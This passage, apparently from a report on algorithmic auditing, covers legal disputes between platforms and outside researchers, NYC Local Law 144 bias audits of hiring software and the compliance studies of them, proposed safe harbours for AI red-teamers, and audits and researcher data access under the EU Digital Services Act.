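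Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, the acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, told him that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research", which removed the company's legal excuse. He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". But he said it was not the commission's role to settle individual disputes between Facebook and outsiders, and he did not tell Facebook to restore the accounts, so the company still decided who could have one. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy, called on Facebook to restore the accounts.

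### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

Three weeks before Facebook closed the New York accounts, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, shut down a similar project in Germany. It had launched a browser add-on in March 2020 to study how Instagram, which Facebook owns, ranks the pictures in a user's feed. About 1,500 volunteers installed the add-on.

AlgorithmWatch concluded from the data that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people if their pictures contained no text. It acknowledged that this was not a precise audit of the algorithm. Facebook denied both findings and twice said the research had flaws, without specifying them.

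In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. It said that the add-on broke its ban on automated data collection and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that "we did not threaten to sue them" and that the company had tried to find a way for the project to continue without violating privacy.

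Facebook's privacy complaint was more specific here than in the New York case. Volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part, and Facebook argued that collecting these broke the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data immediately on arrival, as anyone could check in the published code. Immediate deletion greatly reduces the risk to those people, but it does not fully answer the complaint, because the data still reached the server.

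No court or regulator ruled on either argument, and Facebook did not close an account or file a lawsuit. AlgorithmWatch still ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data, leaving only anonymised copies with its media partners. It said an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

AlgorithmWatch went public only after hearing about the New York case, and it suspects that other groups have given up quietly. If it is right, platforms deter research more often than the known disputes suggest. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that the Federal Trade Commission backed the New York project, which was an overstatement. Levine had supported research into opaque business practices in general but declined to take sides in the dispute.

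### US hacking law and terms of service

In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms could be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It was unclear whether a user who broke a site's terms had exceeded authorised access.

Christo Wilson, who later led the pymetrics audit, and other academics challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court in 2016. They wanted to create accounts for fictitious people to test whether hiring websites discriminated, but the sites' terms banned false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms in this way would not violate the Act, and he dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

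A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court held that people do not exceed their authorisation when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. It left open whether a contract or policy alone, without a technical barrier, could put information off limits.

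Neither ruling stops a platform from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract.

### X sues the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that reports on harmful content, under both contract law and the anti-hacking law. The group monitors posts more than it audits algorithms, but platform auditors often collect data in similar ways.

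For a report in February 2023, the group used the tool SNScrape to copy posts from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated. It estimated that these accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. X also alleged that the group had borrowed a login from another non-profit, the European Climate Foundation, to search X's data on Brandwatch, a commercial analysis service.

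X claimed that the copying broke its terms of service, and that using the borrowed login violated the anti-hacking law and interfered with Brandwatch's contract. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars, saying at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing the group's publications.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.* in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in the order (available on FindLaw). He applied California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which helps courts end weak lawsuits against public speech early. The defendant must first show that the claims arise from speech on a public issue, and the company that sued must then show that it will probably win. Breyer decided that gathering data for a report counts as part of the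 speech, even if the center gathered it improperly.

X's contract claim failed because X sought damages only for losses caused by advertisers' reactions to the report. At the hearing, X conceded that it had alleged no losses that would have occurred if the group had copied the posts without telling anyone.

Breyer gave two main reasons why X could not recover that money. First, contract law generally limits damages to losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the agreement. The group accepted the terms in 2019, before Elon Musk bought the company and began restoring banned accounts, so it could not have predicted these losses. Second, X had not sued for defamation, and the US Constitution prevents a company from using a contract claim to avoid the strict requirements of defamation law.

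The hacking claim failed for a similar reason. X said it had spent more than $5,000 investigating how the group got the data, but Breyer dismissed the claim because X had not adequately alleged a "loss" under the Act (order's conclusion, in HackerNoon's *Court Strikes Breach of Contract Claims by Musk-Led X*, 2024). He cited *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court had also held that such a loss must come from technical harm (*X (Formerly Twitter) v CCDH*).

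Breyer did not decide whether the group had broken X's terms, or whether a ban on scraping (automated copying of web pages) conflicts with public policy. Supporters of the group read the decision more broadly than that. In a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that the law protects "anyone who scrapes publicly available websites and publishes newsworthy information about the data".

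A platform with direct costs might do better in court. Breyer discussed an earlier case in which anti-abortion activists had secretly filmed Planned Parenthood's staff. Planned Parenthood could recover the cost of improving its security because it would probably have spent that money even if the activists had never published the videos. X asked to add the cost of responding to the data collection to its complaint, but Breyer was not persuaded that security was relevant to the case, according to *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* on Eric Goldman's blog.

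Researchers gained another possible defence that May, when a different California judge dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge found that X's contract claims conflicted with federal copyright law. Other judges do not have to follow his reasoning.

X appealed against Breyer's decision. It argues that the case is about unlawful access to its data and that the group was engaged in activism, not newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeal judge at the hearing questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

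### Winning a case and paying for it

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also told Breyer that letting the contract claim proceed would expose it to ruinous legal costs. He called that argument "emotional rather than legal", because the law allows big companies with a sound claim to sue small non-profits. Researchers deciding whether to publish still have to consider those legal costs.

Suppose a company sues a non-profit for $10 million, and the non-profit would spend $1 million defending itself. If it has a 5% chance of losing, its expected cost is $1.5 million, two-thirds of which is the cost of the defence. A precedent that cuts the chance of losing to 1% still leaves an expected cost of $1.1 million. The non-profit would gain more from a rule that ends the case early and makes the company pay the non-profit's legal fees.

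Anti-SLAPP laws can protect critics from lawsuits meant to silence them, but only where those laws apply. X sued Media Matters, a non-profit that had criticised content on the platform, in a federal court in Texas. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that this choice of court let Musk avoid an anti-SLAPP motion. X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore.

Media Matters' lawyers said the suits had cost it millions of dollars and led it to lay off more than a dozen employees, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Advocate, citing *The New York Times*, puts its legal fees at over $15 million in 20 months. The group was also facing a federal investigation, so that total may not be due to X alone. These costs did not depend on a court finding its reports wrong.

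Media Matters countersued and won an order blocking the foreign cases. In December 2025 an appeal court overturned the order because the group had waited too long to act (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). The ruling left the group with cases to fight in other countries.

Defending a case may also have become more expensive in California and the other western states covered by the Ninth Circuit appeal court. In October 2025 the court ruled that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion under California law can no longer appeal immediately, according to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025). They may have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court can rule that it should have ended at the start.

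### Studying Facebook with Meta's permission

Researchers can avoid these fights by using data that a platform provides, but then they depend on what it chooses to give them. AlgorithmWatch argues that Facebook's data is too unreliable to depend on. A few days before the British election of December 2019, almost half of the British ads in Facebook's public Ad Library disappeared. Researchers who collect ads independently can at least notice such a gap. European law now gives some researchers a right to platform data, but elsewhere platforms mostly decide whether to give access.

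Meta gave much deeper access to academics studying Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. With Meta's help, the researchers could change what consenting users saw, which an extension that only records ads cannot do. In one experiment, some users got a chronological feed for three months, while others kept Facebook's algorithmic feed.

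The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study had stronger safeguards than most commissioned audits. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. Meta agreed not to block any paper on the basis of its findings. But Meta's staff controlled the raw data. The first results, published in 2023, showed that switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political polarisation.

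Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin followed the project as an independent observer. He judged the research trustworthy but did not think future collaborations should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The academics were free to report what they found, but they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and what they could study with it.

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election, while the feed experiment was running, and that users had seen less untrustworthy news as a result. The two feeds could still be compared fairly as they were at the time, but the people who kept the algorithmic feed were not getting Facebook's usual algorithm, so the results may not apply to normal periods.

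The researchers who ran the study replied that they had already warned that the results might differ at another time or with another algorithm. Meta said it had publicly announced its emergency election measures. Both replies answer a charge of concealment better than they answer the doubt about what the experiment measured. Meta could have reduced that doubt by giving the academics a dated record of every relevant change to the feed, which they could have published with the results.

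### Testing generative AI under the developer's terms

Terms of service can also deter people from testing generative AI. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone write a scam or build a weapon, a tester has to ask it to, and the request looks like the misuse that developers prohibit. A developer that detects the request may suspend the account, perhaps before the tester finishes the work. The tester may also worry about being sued.

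*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers protect good-faith testers in two ways. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue testers who follow agreed rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Edelson and McCoy would have needed the technical safe harbour most, because Facebook's main power over them was its control of their accounts.

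Some developers had already promised not to take legal action against people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal users' data, but these promises often did not cover research into biased or dangerous answers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues called for reporting schemes that cover a wider range of flaws and protect the people who report them. They also wanted a standard report form and a way to send each report to every affected developer, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others.

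Any safe harbour of this kind needs somebody to decide who is acting in good faith. Facebook said the New York researchers violated users' privacy, and X describes the Center for Countering Digital Hate as activists who manipulated its data. If the company decides, it can exclude the critics who most need protection. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, and that researchers should be able to appeal when a developer suspends their accounts.

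## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits. In 2021 New York City made audits of hiring software compulsory with Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since enforcement began on 5 July 2023, an employer may not use certain software to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

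### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to give each person a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human reviewer's.

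The law can cover software that only screens people for interviews, though according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover software that looks for potential candidates and invites them to apply.

The auditor has to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The Northeastern audit of pymetrics left out these combinations. The law does not require the auditor to look at age or disability, or to check whether the software picks people who do the job well.

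The employer posts the summary on the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software and what the software will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

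The New York City Administrative Code (2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for repeat violations. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example.

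| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

The women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If the software had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the rule's threshold.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no passing score. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.78, or 0.30, can keep using the software. The department's rule includes a sample audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a low ratio could help someone suing under them. This gives an employer with bad results a reason not to publish.

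When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. Employers set their own cut-offs, as Gerchick and colleagues point out, so the published ratio may be a poor guide to who advances.

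### What employers still decide

An employer judges for itself whether the law covers its software. Two companies could buy the same product and combine its score with an interview and a work sample. If the first gives the score 40% of the weight and the other two 30% each, it needs an audit. If the second weights all three equally, it doesn't need one. Applicants cannot see these weights, and they have no formal way to challenge the company's judgement.

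Before the rules were final, civil society groups often asked the department to drop the test of how much the software assists a decision, while industry commenters wanted to keep it, according to a review of the public comments in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). The department kept the test. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

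The employer also hires the auditor. The rule disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the department does not approve auditors, so an employer can look for a lenient one. Gujarat certified its auditors even under its old system.

The rules on data are also loose. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, but an employer may limit these to one region or period, and the summary should then explain why. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data", for which the department has set no standards. Several employers may pool their records in one audit, which can hide poor results at individual employers, much as pymetrics' overall figures hid poor results for some positions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the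 auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

### A search for the audits

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to search for them as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. After checking what the students had found and writing to the employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

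| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that the law didn't cover it. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Some employers may have posted their documents where the students couldn't find them, or emailed notices, which the students would not have received because they didn't submit applications.

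Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, because they don't know which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

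Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The audited software may have been that even-handed, but auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

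Withholding a bad audit result can be rational for an employer because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 for a year of violations ($1,500 a day). They know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not reply when they asked about the removal, and it may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the software.

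### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Getting the data was a common problem. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor that built the software often holds the records, and the law doesn't require it to hand them over. Two interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data they needed. Another had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it. So a company that isn't formally being audited may still control what the auditor sees.

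The same auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. The city forbids auditors to guess these from names or other clues, but interviewees said it still happened. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because the US population is evenly split.

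The interviewees disagreed about auditor independence. Many had worked for their clients before. Some sold audits together with advice on fixing the software, while others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. Two noted that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One argued for closer ties, saying that helping clients manage their data improved the audit. That is plausible where the records are disorganized, but an auditor that has helped prepare the data then has to judge its own work. Some employers had used their own staff as auditors, reasoning that another department counted as independent, although the rule excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the company.

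### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 employers and vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found a much lower figure, nine in 386 (2.3%), partly because they counted individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of ratios were low and the low ones were spread at random, about 42% of full audits would have at least one. The later collection is also larger and was made when the law had been in force for longer.

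Missing data makes the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose the software in the earlier example had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and none were selected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would drop from 0.80 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and all were selected, the ratio would rise to 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, but even when they assumed the same mix of races and sexes as among the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

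Some audits hardly tested the software. About 16% of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Several employers also seemed to have posted results from the same analysis. The audits of HireVue's software on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably overlapped in this way. The rules allow employers to pool their data, but a JetBlue applicant could not tell how JetBlue's own applicants had fared.

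### Enforcement

The department relied on complaints to find violations, and applicants cannot sue under the law. The department asks people who complain to name the software and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant whose employer illegally gave no notice is unlikely to know that software was used. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

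In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. They also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

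Nobody has shown that all 17 possible violations were real, but the gap is large, and both offices could read the documents involved. The Comptroller found that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Such weak checking makes it safer for an employer to publish a poor audit, just as the lack of repeat measurements did for auditors in Gujarat.

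The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their software. DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement and suggested they consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also predicted stricter enforcement. Both firms sell help with compliance, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement.

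WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. Its commissioner is now Sam Levine, who in his previous job at the Federal Trade Commission rejected Facebook's legal excuse for shutting out the New York University researchers. The commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to Local Law 144, the department could demand records showing how much weight an employer gives to a score.

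The city council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). But the audit rules do not seem to have changed, and no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### The case for the law

The law did make some employers publish figures that the public had never seen. In 2021, readers had to accept a legal agreement to see HireVue's audit. In 2024, impact ratios for HireVue's products were on the websites of companies that used them. Even the criticism by Gerchick and colleagues depended on the law, which requires employers to disclose how many people the auditor left out. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

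A narrow test should also be easier to enforce than a broad one. An inspector can check whether a table has the required ratios, and whether each follows from the numbers beside it, without deciding what makes an algorithm fair. The Comptroller's findings partly support this argument, since careful readers spotted possible problems that the department had missed. But this advantage applies only after an employer has posted an audit. To know whether an employer should have posted one, an inspector has to find out how its recruiters make decisions, which is much harder.

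Wright and colleagues, critics of the law, think it may do the most good inside companies, by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. The employer that stopped using such software in New York is some evidence of this. It is not known whether applicants there now face less discrimination, since the people replacing the software may be just as biased.

Their main proposal is to define the covered software by what it does. Any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer used the result. An employer could then no longer avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters give the score less weight. They also propose that employers file reports in a standard format in one public database.

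## Audits and researchers' access under the EU Digital Services Act

New York lets employers judge for themselves whether they need an audit, but under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Commission decides which online platforms and search engines must be audited. It publishes a list of those it considers "very large", meaning that at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to commission yearly audits of ChatGPT. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. The Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

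Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, auditors hired by a very large online platform check each year whether it is obeying the Act. Under Article 40, researchers whom the platform does not choose can demand data from it to study its effects on society. The Commission enforces both articles and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### How the audits work

The platform picks and pays its auditor, but Article 37 restricts the choice. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. These rules are fairly loose. A firm can audit a platform's content moderation while advising it on tax, and the ten-year limit is much longer than the three years Gujarat allowed under its old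 system.

The platform must give auditors the data they need, let them into its premises and answer their questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. These duties give auditors more than ORCAA or the Northeastern team could have demanded by law, but disputes over access continue. FTI Consulting wrote in its audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had "reduced evidence collection in some areas".

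For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the auditor cannot reach an opinion, the report must explain why. A single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to answer the auditor's recommendations in writing, and must justify any it refuses. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. FTI finished its report on X on 27 August 2024, and X's response is dated 27 September. The publication deadline fell in late November.

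Before publishing an audit report, the platform may remove confidential information about itself or its users, as well as details that would expose weaknesses in its security, undermine public security or harm users. The public copy of FTI's report, for instance, leaves out the auditors' names. The Commission and the national regulator still receive the full text, with the platform's reasons for each removal. The platform may not remove a result just because it is embarrassing, so the rules as written pass the proportionality test.

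### Two rounds of mostly negative opinions

The first reports, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) attributes 17 of them to three large accountancy firms. EY audited ten services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, while Deloitte audited four and KPMG three. FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) credits EY with nine services, but the clients it names account for ten.

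KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG's own audits are among those it compares.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Duties with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Duties with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |

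For the first year, KPMG's 84% amounts to 16 reports, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18, apparently because it includes two reports that KPMG groups separately. In the second year, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, and EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. Only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat received better opinions. Two newly designated services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025.

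The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform complies with its duties. A platform with 75 duties and a 2% chance of failing each one independently would have a 78% chance of failing at least one, and so of receiving a negative overall opinion. This is why negative findings on individual duties could almost halve while the share of negative overall opinions barely moved.

Even the figures for individual duties can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with the platform. Wikipedia met all 77 of its duties in the first round of audits but had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. Its auditor had given one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so a few negative opinions could have greatly raised Wikipedia's share.

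The third round was still arriving in December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI found Pornhub in breach of its duty to protect minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk, but FTI rejected the argument.

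### The duties that auditors declined to judge

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 of Facebook's duties on which EY gave no opinion in the first round, and six of TikTok's on which KPMG gave none. Both lists include the duties to protect minors, to assess the risks the platform poses to society, and to give researchers public data. The auditors said that the Commission, which was investigating the platforms over these duties, might hold important evidence they had not seen.

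The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. The Act requires auditors to provide "reasonable assurance", a demanding standard, so some caution is understandable. But Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and he argues that an investigation makes a second opinion more useful. EY recorded that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work.

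X's auditor, FTI, judged the company's handling of risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject. FTI protected itself by stating in its report that its opinions did not prejudge any EU proceedings, and other firms could have done the same.

### X changes its auditor

FTI's report on X was among the most critical of the first round. FTI found that X had broken nine duties, by Zornetta's count. It wrote that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts people see, and that X seemed to treat accounts with large followings differently from others.

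X accepted some recommendations and refused others in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It fixed a contact page that had made it hard for authorities and users in several countries to find the right form. It refused to change how it enforced its rules on popular accounts, saying that their wider reach justified different handling. According to Albert, X also refused the recommendations on assessing and reducing risks, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

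X then replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties over about ten months. BDO gave 51 of them a positive opinion, with or without comments. For another 14, the situation the duty covers had not arisen, so BDO looked only at how X planned to handle it. BDO did not judge the other ten because the Commission was investigating them.

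BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of those ten gaps, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". But the rule BDO quotes in the same report requires at least one negative finding for an overall negative opinion, and BDO made none. Because the overall opinion was negative in both years, a reader who looked only at that would miss that X had gone from nine reported breaches to zero.

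Some of that change may reflect real improvement by X. FTI had faulted X's public reports on content moderation, X promised to add the missing information, and BDO passed the reports. But FTI had made negative findings on X's risk assessments, while BDO made no finding on them, and the change of auditor is the obvious explanation.

Albert takes this as a sign that platforms can capture the audit system by replacing auditors they dislike. He has no direct evidence of X's motive, and changing auditors is legal and sometimes healthy. Other platforms' choices also complicate his account. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative finding, and AliExpress, the only other platform to change auditors between the first two rounds, switched from KPMG to FTI, so a critical auditor can evidently still find clients. But the law lets a platform drop an auditor after a single report without giving a reason.

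### How closely the auditors looked

Even when auditors gave an opinion, they often measured the platform against its own standards. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations, and its report left Meta to define ambiguous terms. BDO likewise made X responsible for interpreting the duties and setting benchmarks. Before the first audits, Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation had warned that companies could supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework" (quoted in Zornetta).

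An audit's result can depend on whether the auditor has worked out what the law requires. The Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY, Facebook's auditor, did not raise the problem, and Holznagel thinks this was because it had never worked out what the duty demanded. EY's tests were also modest, as far as its report describes them. It inspected one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content.

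EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms in general. EY did compare YouTube's code with its public explanation of how it recommends videos, and found that the main factors matched. EY does not seem to have assessed for itself whether the recommendations harm people, which is what worries most critics.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found similar inconsistency in how auditors assessed one duty, which requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising. Auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour, but judged eight platforms popular with influencers compliant. Holznagel and Albert also published their criticisms with the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, so the three sources are not entirely independent. Holznagel had read most of the first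 reports and drew his main examples from EY. Zornetta independently reaches similar conclusions, finding that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes.

The audits still produced information that outsiders did not have. Zornetta found that auditors had identified significant errors in nearly all the platforms' transparency reports. The audits also showed how Facebook interprets the law. The company blocks people for 24 hours once they have posted clearly illegal content seven times in a year, which it counts as "frequently". Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and a regulator or campaign group can now challenge it.

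### What researchers can demand

Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base (Ireland, for X) decides whether to approve the request. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data they request and can keep it safe, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or children, or the platform's efforts to reduce those risks.

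If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. FTI noticed that X's internal procedures at first left out this requirement.

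A researcher who wants to know how often a video app recommends dieting videos to teenagers might ask for the scores its algorithm gave each video. The company might object that the scores would reveal how the algorithm works, and offer a count of the dieting videos recommended to each age group instead. The Digital Services Coordinator would then decide whether the count is good enough. By contrast, Meta controlled the data in its study of the 2020 election.

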